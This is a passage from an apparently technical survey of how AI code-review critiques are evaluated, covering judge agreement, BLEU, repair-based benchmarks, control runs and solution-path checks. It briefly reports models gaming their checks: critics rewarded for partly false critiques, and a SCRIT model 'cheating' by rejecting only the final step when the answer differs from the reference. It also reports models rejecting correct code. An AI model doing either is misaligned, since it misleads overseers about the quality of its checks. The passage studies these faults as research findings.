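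The experts judged the code itself with 98.4% accuracy, so a checker who already knows that the code is buggy may still accept a false explanation of why. Checkers are less likely to make this mistake if they write down what the fault is, where it occurs and what it causes before reading the critique.

### How reliable the matching is

Most recent studies have a language model decide which claims match, so their results depend on how well it does this. Researchers usually test it by comparing its decisions with those of people. Simple agreement can be misleading, however. If two people each label 80% of comments "no match" at random, they will still agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

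*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Zeng and colleagues had three experts and several versions of Gemini 2.5 match recorded changes to 100 reviews. Every pair of judges, whether human or model, agreed with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.87. This suggests a model can replace a person for this task, at least when the recorded changes are clearly described.

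Pereira and colleagues report less agreement. Three experts sorted 60 comments written by GPT-5.2 into those that named the known bug, other valid suggestions and noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same label as the majority of the experts for 71.7% of the comments. The experts also disagreed often with each other, with any two agreeing on 48% to 75% of the comments.

The task was harder than in SWR-Bench because the experts also had to separate valid suggestions from noise, which is partly a matter of opinion. Claude agreed with the experts fairly well about which comments identified the bug. Its most common error was labelling such a comment as only a valid suggestion, which would make the measured recall too low. A Claude model also wrote the bug descriptions, so the judge may favour comments with similar wording.

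Errors by the judge matter most when a reviewer finds few bugs. Let *r* be the reviewer's true recall, *s* the share of real matches that the judge recognizes, and *e* the share of missed bugs that it wrongly counts as found. Then:

measured recall = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*e*

Suppose *s* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.05. A reviewer that finds 30% of the bugs gets a measured recall of 30.5%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. But a reviewer that finds only 4% gets 8.4%, about twice its true recall. When recall is low, it is therefore worth having a person check every match the judge reports, and there will be few to check.

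### Scoring by word overlap

Before language models could do the matching, researchers usually compared the wording of a generated review with that of a human-written one. Exact match requires identical text. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words the two texts share.

Comparing a critique's wording with a human reviewer's comment is not a good way to tell whether the critique found a bug. Suppose the reviewer wrote "Use max here" about a function that merges intervals. The critique "This assignment discards the larger end" describes the same bug but shares no words with the reviewer's comment. "Use min here" shares two of the reviewer's three words, but following it would introduce a new bug.

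Zeng and colleagues found that BLEU can rank reviews in the wrong order. They asked experts to choose the better review in each of 1,000 pairs, then compared the experts' choices with the rankings from several automatic methods.

| Method | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| Matching against the recorded changes | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| A language model's overall score from 1 to 10 | 0.31 to 0.45 |
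| BLEU | −0.41 to −0.35 |

The negative values mean that BLEU tended to favour the review that the experts considered worse. Code-Reviewer, an older model, had a much higher BLEU score than PR-Review, but PR-Review's F1 score for identifying recorded changes was about three times as high. Code-Reviewer's comments were short and informal, like those of human reviewers, and often too vague to identify a problem.

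A single human review is also a poor standard because reviewers notice different things. Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, used 280 requests from Code Review Stack Exchange, where programmers ask for feedback on their code. In the site's data, the answer accepted by the person asking had the most votes only half the time.

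Heumüller and Ortmeier asked four judges to rank a comment by ChatGPT-3.5 alongside the three most popular human answers. The judges ranked ChatGPT's comments significantly higher than even the accepted answers. Heumüller and Ortmeier caution that ChatGPT's polished writing may have swayed the judges, although they had told the judges to ignore style. Ranking against several answers allows for differences of opinion, but it doesn't establish whether a comment is true. c-CRAB, another benchmark, tests the repair that a review leads to instead of comparing texts.

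### Unmatched claims and precision

Because a claim that matches no recorded bug may still be true, matching measures recall better than precision.

Suppose that a critique makes *n* claims, of which *m* match a recorded bug and *t* are true but unmatched. Then:

- matched share = *m* / *n*
- precision = (*m* + *t*) / *n*

If the matches are correct, precision is at least the matched share. In the interval example, the only recorded bug is the lost end, so the matched share is 1/7. But the tests in the previous section also confirmed claim 5, that the function changes the caller's list. Treating every unmatched claim as a false alarm would wrongly count claim 5 as an error.

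Real critiques also correctly report problems that people have overlooked. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Although most of these answers were not about code and a persuasive critique could have influenced the reviewers, the additional problems are unlikely to have all been imaginary.

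The same uncertainty affects the precision figures in SWR-Bench. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PR-Review had a precision of 16.7%. On pull requests with recorded changes, about a third of its comments matched a recorded change. The overall figure is half as high because every comment on a "clean" pull request counts as false. The search for later bug fixes makes it less likely that those pull requests contain serious bugs, but it can't rule out bugs that nobody has found yet.

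Zeng and colleagues examined 100 of PR-Review's unmatched comments about what the code does. They attributed 48% to a failure to consider the surrounding code. In the astronomy library astropy, for example, the tool warned that unpacking a variable could cause an error, although the same commit ensured that the variable was always a tuple. Another 16% were too vague to act on, though not necessarily false.

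None of the named categories covered correct reports of unrecorded problems, possibly because such reports were rare. But the researchers were looking for the causes of errors and may not have tested whether each comment was wrong.

Recall has a similar but smaller problem, because unrecorded bugs may be harder to find. A model that finds a third of the known bugs could find a much smaller share of all the bugs in the code.

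To measure a critique's precision, a checker has to examine the claims that don't match the known bug separately. The checker should mark each of these claims "undecided" until then. If there are too many to check, a random sample will give an estimate.

Asking the model to review the code with the reference fix applied also helps. If it still reports the same bug, it probably did not recognize the fault in the original version, even though its claim matched the known bug. For the merge function, a model might claim that `out[-1][1]` loses the larger end in both versions. That is true of the original code but false of the fixed code, so a checker who saw only the first review would give the model too much credit.

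## Judging a critique by the repair it leads to

A critique that correctly describes a bug should help somebody remove it. This allows a check in which nobody has to compare the wording of the critique with a record of the bug:

1. Choose a program with a known bug and a test that the program fails and the reference fix passes.
2. Ask the reviewer for a critique without showing it the test.
3. Give the program and the critique to a second model, the *fixer*, and let it revise the program. The fixer doesn't see the test either, since it could otherwise write code that merely satisfies the test.
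4. Run the test on the revised program.

A pass shows that the critique was enough to guide this fixer, given what the fixer could work out by itself, but not that every claim in the critique was true. Suppose the fixer receives all seven claims about the merge function. It could act on claim 1, replace `end` with `max(out[-1][1], end)` and ignore the rest. The revised function would pass a test with `[[1, 10], [2, 3]]`, although claims 4 and 6 are false. Even claim 6 alone might lead to a pass, because a fixer looking for a sorting problem could notice the error in the end value a few lines down. To learn which claim helped, the checker has to give the fixer one claim at a time.

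A failed repair is also ambiguous, because a critique can be right without explaining how to fix the bug. Deng and colleagues audited Arbiter's explanations and found 163 that correctly identified a real bug. Of these, 82.2% located the cause, but only 54.0% suggested a fix. When an explanation doesn't suggest a fix, the fixer has to work one out, and a weak fixer may fail.

### How c-CRAB turns review comments into tests

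In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to real pull requests. To build their March 2026 benchmark, c-CRAB, they started with 1,313 comments by human reviewers on 671 pull requests and kept those that passed three filters.

| Condition for keeping a comment | Comments left |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 judged it specific and possible to test | 595 |
| GPT-5.2 wrote a test that failed on the reviewed code and passed on the later, corrected code | 481 |
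| The fixer passed the test after reading the human comment | 234 |

The fixer was Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last filter removes comments that this fixer can't act on, so that a later failure is more likely to come from the critique. Because of this filter, human reviewers score 100% by construction, so their score doesn't measure how well people review code. The benchmark also lacks comments that are hard to act on.

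Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code under review. The other 192 inspect its text, for example by searching for a certain name or pattern.

One of the tests that run the code comes from python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots. A function that validates a keyboard's layout accessed `keyboard[0][0]` before checking that the rows were sequences. A human reviewer pointed out that the input `[1]` would raise an exception. Codex reported the same problem in different words and added the inputs `[]` and `[[]]`. The two comments score zero on BLEU, the word-overlap measure described earlier. But the fixer used Codex's comment to write code that returned `False` for `[1]`, as the test required, so the comment received credit.

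The test for another pull request, from the analytics program PostHog, requires one particular fix. The code stored a list of column names, each in a `CharField` with a limit of 200 characters. A human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit. Claude Code also warned that 200 characters might be too few, but suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it. The test looks for `TextField` in the source code, so the revision failed.

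Zhang and colleagues defend this result by arguing that a higher limit only postpones the problem. That is a fair objection to the suggested fix, but Claude Code's claim about the limit was true. The human reviewer's reason is weaker. The reviewer said that three names of 60 characters would not fit, but the limit applies to each name separately in the line that Zhang and colleagues print. A checker who judged every claim in a critique by whether the critique led to a pass would accept the reviewer's mistaken reason and reject Claude Code's correct warning.

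### What the c-CRAB scores measure

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests that run the code | Tests that inspect its text | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

At least one of the four tools led to a pass on 97 of the 234 tests (41.5%). Claude Code's lead over Codex comes entirely from the tests that inspect text. On the tests that run the code, both passed 16 of 42, although Codex wrote a quarter as many comments. Devin passed 13, which is too small a difference to rank it below them.

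Most of the tools' comments may have been useful despite the low scores. Two annotators examined 92 of the comments, from six pull requests, and judged 77 (84%) useful, meaning that they pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement. Six pull requests are a small sample, but the result is plausible because c-CRAB, like any comparison with known bugs, gives no credit for correct comments about other problems.

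Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tests the fixer passes without a critique. The fixer is very unlikely to replace a `CharField` with a `TextField` by chance, but a capable fixer might well fix the unsafe `keyboard[0][0]` on its own. The missing figure therefore probably matters most for the 42 tests that run the code.

### RealCritic

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, also judged critiques by the repairs they led to, but for mathematics and multiple-choice questions instead of code. Their reason was again that a critique can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. Graduate students examined one model's critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems and found faulty analysis in about a third of the critiques that reached the right verdict.

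RealCritic contains 2,093 solutions, about half of them correct. The same model critiques a solution and then corrects it, so the score doesn't separate the two skills. A model that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50%. GPT-4o averaged 55.1%, slightly above that baseline but below the 58.6% it scored when solving the same problems from scratch. Four of the six models did better from scratch than by critiquing.

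The best critic, o1-mini, improved from 59.3% to 65.6%. Some of this gain may be an artefact, because o1-mini scored oddly low on easy material when it answered from scratch. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it got 68.1%, while every other model got at least 86.7%.

Including correct solutions changes the result a lot. On a separate set with only wrong solutions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 41.5% of them. On the mixed set, it scored only 5.8 points above the 50% it would have scored by changing nothing. The losses were worst on specialized questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, half the answers were right before GPT-4o's corrections and only 30.5% were right afterward, so GPT-4o must have spoiled at least 39% of the correct solutions.

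### Training a critic on the outcome of revision

The result of a revision can also serve as a training signal. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL this way. The fixer was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and the critic began as a copy of it. They first fine-tuned the critic on critiques that the model had written with the help of test results. Then, for each program, the critic wrote a group of eight critiques and the fixer revised the program once with each. A critique earned a reward *R* of 1 if the revised program passed all the tests and 0 if it didn't. Training favoured critiques with a high value of

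*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of the eight succeed, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so each success gets about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of contest problems. "Repaired" and "broken" are shares of all programs, so the final success rate is the initial 7.88% plus the repaired share minus the broken share.

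| Feedback given to the fixer | Repaired | Broken | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own critique | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| Raw test results | 2.42% | 1.33% | 8.97% |
| The model's own critique, written with the test results | 3.88% | 0.00% | 11.76% |
| CTRL's critique | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

Without training or test results, the model's critiques barely helped, because they broke nearly as many programs as they repaired. CTRL did as well as an untrained critic that could see the test results. However, its advantage did not hold when GPT-4o was the fixer on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, where CTRL led to 33.39% success and the untrained critic to 35.36%.

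The fixer never got a second attempt without feedback, so some of the rise from 7.88% to 11.76% could come from the second attempt itself. The 3.4-point gap between CTRL and the untrained critic is better evidence of the feedback's effect, since the fixer had a second attempt in both cases.

The reward depends only on the revised program, so a useful critique can earn a high reward even if it is partly false. A published sample shows how this could happen. The task is to count the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The reviewed code counts the two kinds separately and adds the results, so it counts substrings that meet both conditions twice. For "10" and *k* = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3. CTRL's critique covers the overlap but also contains the false claim that the code doesn't consider every substring. Its recommended fix is to check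 all substrings one by one. A fixer that followed this advice would produce a correct but slower program.

CTRL's critiques led to slower code. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the revised programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.54% of the originals. CTRL's critiques also changed the programs more than the untrained critic's did. Some successes may therefore come from rewriting the program from scratch rather than fixing the bug the critique described.

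### Reviews that changed no test results

*Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, November 2026) had two newer models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, review each other's patches for 12 issues from five open-source projects. After each review, the model that wrote the patch decided which comments to accept and could revise it. Hidden tests checked the patch before the review and after any revision.

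Each pairing ran twice on every issue, and 40 of the 48 runs finished. Four patches passed both before and after the review, and the other 36 failed both before and after it.

The lack of repairs is only weak evidence that reviews are useless. For nine of the issues, the models received only the title, and none of those runs passed at any stage, possibly because the titles didn't contain enough information to solve the tasks. The reviewer saw only the patch and could not run code, and the author model could reject a correct comment. The sample is also small. With no repairs in 36 failures, the 95% upper limit on the true repair rate is 8% if the failures were independent. But they come from only 12 issues, and counting each issue once raises the limit to about 22%.

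Accurate diagnoses can also lead to little improvement. The blog LegoFactory (2026) describes a reviewing model that identified the root cause for 69.0% of a set of patches by GLM-5, a strong code-writing model. Revising these patches with its feedback raised the share of solved tasks by 0.4 percentage points. This is a net figure, so newly broken patches may have offset some of the repairs.

### Control runs

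A fixer can find some bugs without help, and any critique tells it to look again. To measure what the content of a critique contributes, the checker has to run the fixer on the same programs with and without it. Suppose that the results are:

| What the fixer receives with the program | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| A critique of some other program | 22% |
| The critique of this program | 35% |

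The fixer repaired 35% of the programs when given critiques, but it would have repaired 20% without them, and receiving a critique of any kind accounts for another 2 points. The content of the critiques accounts for the remaining 13 points.

Whether the 13-point difference could be chance depends on how many programs the fixer repairs with one critique but not the other. With 100 programs, the fixer might repair 16 only with the real critique and 3 only with the unrelated one. If both critiques were equally helpful, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. With 10 programs, the same percentages would be very weak evidence that the real critique helped more.

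The unrelated critique should have about the same length and tone as the real one. If it mentions variables that the program doesn't contain, the fixer can ignore it as irrelevant, which makes the control too easy to beat. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes a stricter design for agents that edit their own code. The editor receives either the failure it has to repair, a different failure of the same category, or a failure of another category. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether the details of the failure matter beyond its category.

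The critique also shouldn't contain the corrected program. Otherwise, the fixer can just copy it, and the test measures how well the reviewer writes code. The instructions for CTRL forbid direct solutions, probably for this reason.

Deng and colleagues ran the first of these controls. They had GPT-OSS-120B revise programs for 12 of the hardest USACO problems up to eight times, and recorded each program's best score out of 100.

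| What GPT-OSS-120B received | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Starting programs, before revision | 12.8 |
| Its previous code only | 28.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and a program that generates a failing input | 35.8 |
| Arbiter's verdict and explanation | 39.1 |

With the verdict and explanation, the score rose by 26.3 points, but 15.7 of those points could be gained without any feedback. The explanation raised the score by 3.3 points more than the input generator did, though the input generator did better on the easiest of the three groups of problems. The critique could account for less than the remaining 10.6 points, because the conditions also used different amounts of computation.

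Other studies differ on how much a critique's content matters. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), coding agents improved their work when they received the original request a second time, and improved it further with specific feedback. *SWE-Review* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that revising with reviews gained 3.7 times as much as generating new solutions independently. This comparison accounts for extra attempts, but not for the benefit of revising existing code.

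*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested small code models and included a placebo, a message with the same form as real feedback but no content. In six follow-up experiments, the placebo did as well as the two strongest kinds of content, which were the model's own nearly correct code and a trace of its execution. Neither kind of content was a critique, and larger models may make better use of details. Still, the result shows that a gain over doing nothing can disappear when the control looks like feedback.

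In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), neither kind of review increased the number of tasks solved. The original patches solved 33 of 44 tasks. Patches revised after an ordinary review solved 32, and those revised after a review that followed a set of verification procedures solved 33.

### Running the fixer on correct programs

A fixer that receives a false alarm may break a working program. A test set that contains only buggy programs can't reveal this, so the checker needs a second run on correct ones. Let *q* be the share of programs that are correct before the review, *f* the share of wrong programs that the fixer repairs, and *b* the share of correct programs that it breaks. Then:

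change in success = (1 − *q*)*f* − *qb*

With *f* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.10, the success rate rises by 12.5 percentage points if half the programs are correct, but falls by 5.5 points if 90% are correct. The same critic can therefore raise the success rate on hard tasks and lower it on easy ones.

In the CTRL experiments, GPT-4o critiqued Qwen2.5-Coder's programs, and Qwen2.5-Coder revised them over five rounds. On CodeContests, where few of the first attempts were right, the success rate rose from 7.88% to 12.48%. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems, it fell from 77.83% to 74.60%. The revisions repaired about a fifth of the wrong MBPP+ programs but broke about a tenth of the correct ones, and there were far more correct programs to begin with.

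*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* reports a newer, more encouraging result. In a separate experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a review with verification procedures broke only 2 of 407 passing patches and repaired 8 failing ones. The experiment had no ordinary review of the same patches for comparison, so it is unclear whether the procedures were responsible for this result.

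Counting broken programs still misses many false alarms. If the fixer responds to claim 6 by sorting the intervals a second time, the merge function returns the same results and passes the same tests as before. The fixer may also break a program through an error of its own. The checker should therefore also run the fixer on the correct programs without a critique, and count only the additional breakage against the critique.

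The table shows which of these controls the main studies included.

| Study | Revision without feedback | Unrelated critique | Correct programs or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (c-CRAB) | No | No | No |
| Tang and colleagues (RealCritic) | No, but the models also solved each problem from scratch | No | Yes, about half |
| Xie and colleagues (CTRL) | No | No | Yes, all first attempts that were correct |
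| Shakhabov | No | No | Yes, but only four finished runs |
| Deng and colleagues (Arbiter) | Yes | No | No, programs with full marks stayed unchanged |

None of the five gave the fixer a critique of a different program as a control, so even in the Arbiter experiment, any plausible critique might have produced some of the 10.6-point gain.

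## Checking the explanation against a solution path

A critique can correctly call a program buggy and still blame the wrong thing, and even a successful repair does not rule this out. A solution path makes it possible to check the explanation directly:

1. List the steps of the path, each with a condition that must hold after the program has carried it out.
2. Find the lines of the reviewed code that do the work of each step.
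3. Run the code on a witness input and find the first condition that fails.
4. Compare that step with the cause named in the critique.

For the merge function, the result of the first two steps looks like this:

| Step of the path | Condition afterwards | Reviewed code |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by start | No interval starts earlier than the one before it | `intervals.sort()` |
| Keep the largest end so far | The last end in `out` is the largest end processed so far | `out[-1][1] = end` |
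| Start a new interval after a gap | The new interval starts after all earlier ones have ended | `if start <= out[-1][1]` and `out.append([start, end])` |

The input `[[1, 10], [2, 3], [4, 5]]` is already sorted, so the sorting condition holds. The next table shows the last end in `out` after each interval.

| Interval processed | Largest end so far | Reviewed code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
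| `[1, 10]` | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| `[2, 3]` | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| `[4, 5]` | 10 | 5, in a new interval | 10 |

The reviewed code first fails at `[2, 3]`, where it loses track of the largest end. At `[4, 5]`, it also breaks the condition for starting a new interval, because `[1, 10]` has not ended yet. A critique that attributed the error to the comparison `start <= out[-1][1]` would therefore identify a real violation, but not the first one.

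The checker can test whether the later violation is only a consequence of the original fault by pausing the program after `[2, 3]`, changing the stored end back to 10 and letting it continue. The code then no longer starts a new interval at `[4, 5]`, so the comparison works when the stored end is right. The code still repeats the original fault by overwriting the 10 with 5.

The program can also check the condition itself. If `largest` begins as the end of the first interval, two extra lines at the end of the loop are enough:

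```python
        largest = max(largest, end)
        assert out[-1][1] == largest
```

Checking the reviewed code against a solution path stops the code at its first wrong value and requires only the path, not a reference implementation. The check finds only the first fault on one input, so it can miss a fault that only a different input reveals.

### Tracing intermediate values

Long runs produce too many values to compare by hand. *CoRE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about program execution with answers taken from recorded runs, can help select which ones to check. Its instructions for choosing questions favour the last pass of a loop, the state just after a loop, compound conditions, and variables that change many times. Comparing values between two programs makes sense only for variables that mean the same thing in both, as `out[-1][1]` does here.

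Some critiques describe what happens when the code runs, and the checker can compare that description with a real run. The annotators in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) made this comparison for models that predicted what programs would do. They marked the statement where the model's account first differed from the program's behaviour, and separately recorded why the reasoning as a whole had gone wrong.

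A trace can show that a critique identifies the faulty line but is wrong about what happens on a particular input. In an example from Jin and Chen, a function that should count the digits of a number repeats its loop while `n != 12`, when it should continue until `n` is 0. The model correctly blamed this condition and explained that 12345 shrinks to 12, where the loop stops too early. It then claimed that the loop also stops too early for 11223305. If each pass removes the last digit, that number eventually shrinks to 112, 11, 1 and 0 without ever being 12, so the loop never ends.

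Jin and Chen list this explanation as a misdiagnosis for another reason. The model described the bug as missing logic, while the benchmark labels it as a misused value. They had GPT-4o compare the models' explanations with the benchmarks' labels for buggy programs that the models had correctly rejected. Across five models and three benchmarks, 91% to 100% of the explanations matched the recorded symptom, but only 38% to 75% matched the type of bug.

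Neither range measures diagnosis well. A symptom such as "incorrect output" fits nearly any explanation of a bug, and the digit example counts as a mismatch even though the model named the faulty condition and the value that condition should have used. Comparing the step that fails with the step the critique blames avoids both problems.

### Correct programs that take another path

A program can be correct without following the reference's path. This version of the merge function sweeps over the end points of all the intervals and counts how many intervals are open:

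```python
def merge_sweep(intervals):
    points = []
    for start, end in intervals:
        points.append((start, 0))
        points.append((end, 1))
    out, active = [], 0
    for position, is_end in sorted(points):
        if active == 0:
            first = position
        active += -1 if is_end else 1
        if active == 0:
            out.append([first, position])
    return out
```

For `[[1, 10], [2, 3]]`, the count goes from 1 to 2, back to 1 and then to 0, and the function returns `[[1, 10]]`. A critique that complained that the function never stores the largest end would be true, and a checker who compared the code with the original path would find a step missing, but the function has no bug. The condition to check is that `active` equals the number of intervals that have started but not ended.

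A solution path is therefore best used only to explain a failure that a witness input has already shown. If the code's outputs are right, a departure from the path is an error only if the specification requires the path's method.

When a task has several well-known solutions, the checker can prepare a path for each. *Rubric Is All You Need* (2025) does this when grading students' programs. Its rubrics list several approaches, each with its own criteria. A language model first identifies which approach the student took, then applies only the criteria for that approach. This method still fails if the student used an approach the rubric doesn't list, or if the model picks the wrong one.

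Following a correct path doesn't guarantee correct code either. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) collects 83 contest problems with editorials, which are explanations of the solution by the person who set or tested the problem. GPT-5 solved 67.5% of the problems without an editorial, 68.7% after writing its own and 83.1% when given the expert's. So even with a correct algorithm, GPT-5 wrote failing programs for about one problem in six, and a reviewer who checks only the plan would miss these errors.

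Models also add steps a task does not need. In a study by Hadhoud and colleagues, an expert examined 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and found one with an invented requirement. The problem was about chains of slides that return to their starting point. DeepSeek-R1's editorial required every point to have as many incoming as outgoing slides, which the problem statement does not imply. A model-written solution path needs the same checks as any other reference before anyone uses it to judge code.

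### SCRIT: studying a reference before criticizing

A model can also read a solution path before it writes a critique. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), who also built RealCritic, used this idea to produce training data. Their method, SCRIT, addresses a problem they noticed in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B, which often approved wrong solutions without really checking them.

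SCRIT gives the model a problem, a correct reference solution and another solution to criticize, which the paper calls the student's. The model then works in four stages:

1. It analyses the reference, including the key concepts, the critical steps and likely mistakes.
2. It goes through the student's solution step by step and stops at the first error.
3. It states whether the solution is correct and, if not, which step is the first wrong one.
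4. It corrects the solution, keeping the steps before the error and rewriting the rest.

A model can also use the reference to cheat. It sometimes approved every step before the last, then declared the last one wrong because the answer differed from the reference. To remove such critiques, Tang and colleagues had the same model judge the corrected solution without the reference, and kept the critique only if the model found no errors. Of 665,000 critiques, 51.4% passed. The share was 91.8% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 27.1% for olympiad problems. The method therefore discards most of its critiques on problems where a good critic would be most useful.

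They then trained the model on 170,000 of these critiques, leaving out the references so that it would learn to critique solutions without them. The share of deliberately wrong solutions that it could correct rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. Its score for locating the first error, which also counts whether it recognizes correct solutions, rose from 37.8% to 45.0%. Training on the same amount of data, but with critiques written without a reference, raised that score to only 38.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from the reference. Validation mattered less, since leaving it out in a smaller experiment lowered the score from 40.2% to 37.2%.

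These results all cover mathematics and science, and Tang and colleagues leave code to future work. Studying a reference first should carry over to code, and validation could be stronger there because a corrected program can be run against tests. SCRIT's validator is the same model whose tendency to approve wrong solutions was the original problem.

Stopping at the first error carries over less well to code. In a mathematical solution, a wrong step usually undermines everything after it, but a program can contain several unrelated bugs, and developers want to know about all of them. SCRIT also assumes that different solutions to a problem share the same key strategies, but the sweep and the original merge function have little in common beyond sorting.

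### Scoring reasoning about code

Other researchers score a model's reasoning without a reference, and their results for code are mostly poor. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning from several coding tasks and had experts label it correct or incorrect. One part of this collection contains 252 explanations in which GPT-4o says whether a program has a bug, and 99 of them are incorrect. The three experts agreed almost perfectly on these labels (a kappa of 0.95), so a good automatic scorer should be able to tell the correct explanations from the incorrect ones.

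The table shows how often each method gave correct reasoning a higher score than incorrect reasoning. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Method | Bug detection | Fixes for SWE-bench issues |
|---|---|---|
| ReCEval, scores each step | 45.5% | 54.4% |
| CaSE, scores each step | 67.7% | 48.8% |
| VERA, scores the whole explanation | 71.8% | 64.0% |
| VERA without web search | 67.2% | 48.1% |

Li and colleagues' method, VERA, has a language model judge the reasoning and search the web when it needs to verify a technical claim. It also lowers the score of reasoning that is overconfident about an ambiguous task. Without the search, VERA does no better than guessing on SWE-bench issues. This is a good reason to check explanations against evidence, and a trace of the program would be more direct evidence than a web page.

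One difficulty with scoring steps is combining the scores. Suppose an explanation has ten steps, of which nine score 1 and one scores 0. CaSE averages the scores, which gives 0.9 even if the step that scored 0 is the one that names the bug. ReCEval takes the minimum, which gives 0 even if that step is a harmless aside or the scorer misjudged it.

The first wrong step can be harmless too. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how steps in reasoning models' work depend on each other and found that only 14.4% of the wrong steps led to a wrong final answer. Most of the others (79.6% of all wrong steps) had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. The study covered reasoning in general, but the same can happen in a code review. A model might flag the sorting line of the merge function, drop that claim, and then find the lost end. The checker should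 test the steps that support the final claim and ignore those that the model withdrew.

### Judges that see the reference

A checker can also show the reference to a language model and ask it to judge the reviewed code or the critique. Seeing a correct solution barely helped the models that Sinha and colleagues tested in early 2025 to find witness inputs, but that result may not apply to judging, which is a different task.

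In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Opus judge patches for 300 SWE-bench tasks without running them. In the main experiment, they gave the model a patch and one of the tests that came with the reference fix, and it predicted whether the patch would pass that test. Its F1 score was 91.6%.

About 85% of the tests passed, so a critic could score well by always predicting a pass. It would have a precision of 85%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 91.9%. Claude 3 Opus recognized only about a tenth of the failing tests, even after the researchers began treating its less confident predictions about long tests as failures.

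They also compared different kinds of reference for judging whole patches. The rates in this table follow from their published accuracy, precision and recall. Each range covers different ways of presenting the patch or the task.

| What the critic saw with the patch | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The task description | 6–16% | 73–91% |
| The reference fix | 19–23% | 39–42% |
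| All the tests at once | 1–14% | 75–94% |
| One test at a time, with the results combined | 5–23% | 62–82% |

Yadavally and colleagues conclude that tests are a better reference than the fix, but the F1 scores behind this conclusion are not comparable. Judging one test at a time scored 82.1% and using the fix scored at most 59.1%, but the published figures imply that 69% of the patches counted as correct in the first case and only 31% in the second. Always approving the patch would have scored about 82% and 48%, respectively. By the error rates in the table, the fix was the most useful reference for catching wrong patches.

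The critic also rejected more correct patches when it was given the fix than when it had only the description. This is probably partly because it was asked whether the patch and the fix would have the same functional outcome. Suppose somebody repairs the merge function by adding `max` but leaves `intervals.sort()` in place. The repaired function still changes the caller's list, and the reference does not. A judge asked whether the two are equivalent should answer no, although the specification allows both.

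A better instruction is to name the requirement that the code violates and an input that shows the violation. Someone can then run the code on that input, and differences from the reference solution that violate no requirement are not counted as errors.

Newer models are probably better at such comparisons. Mahmud showed models the correct and the buggy version of a circuit module together, without revealing which was which. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct one in both orders for 98% of the pairs. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer for 20 of the 114 pairs when the order changed, so running a weaker judge in both orders is worthwhile.

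### How requests for explanations and fixes affect the verdict

Models without a reference solution often reject correct code, and GPT-4o did so more often when Jin and Chen asked it to explain its verdict. Their March 2026 study also tested four other models and a third prompt, which asked for both an explanation and a fix if the model rejected the code. The table shows the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected.

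| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

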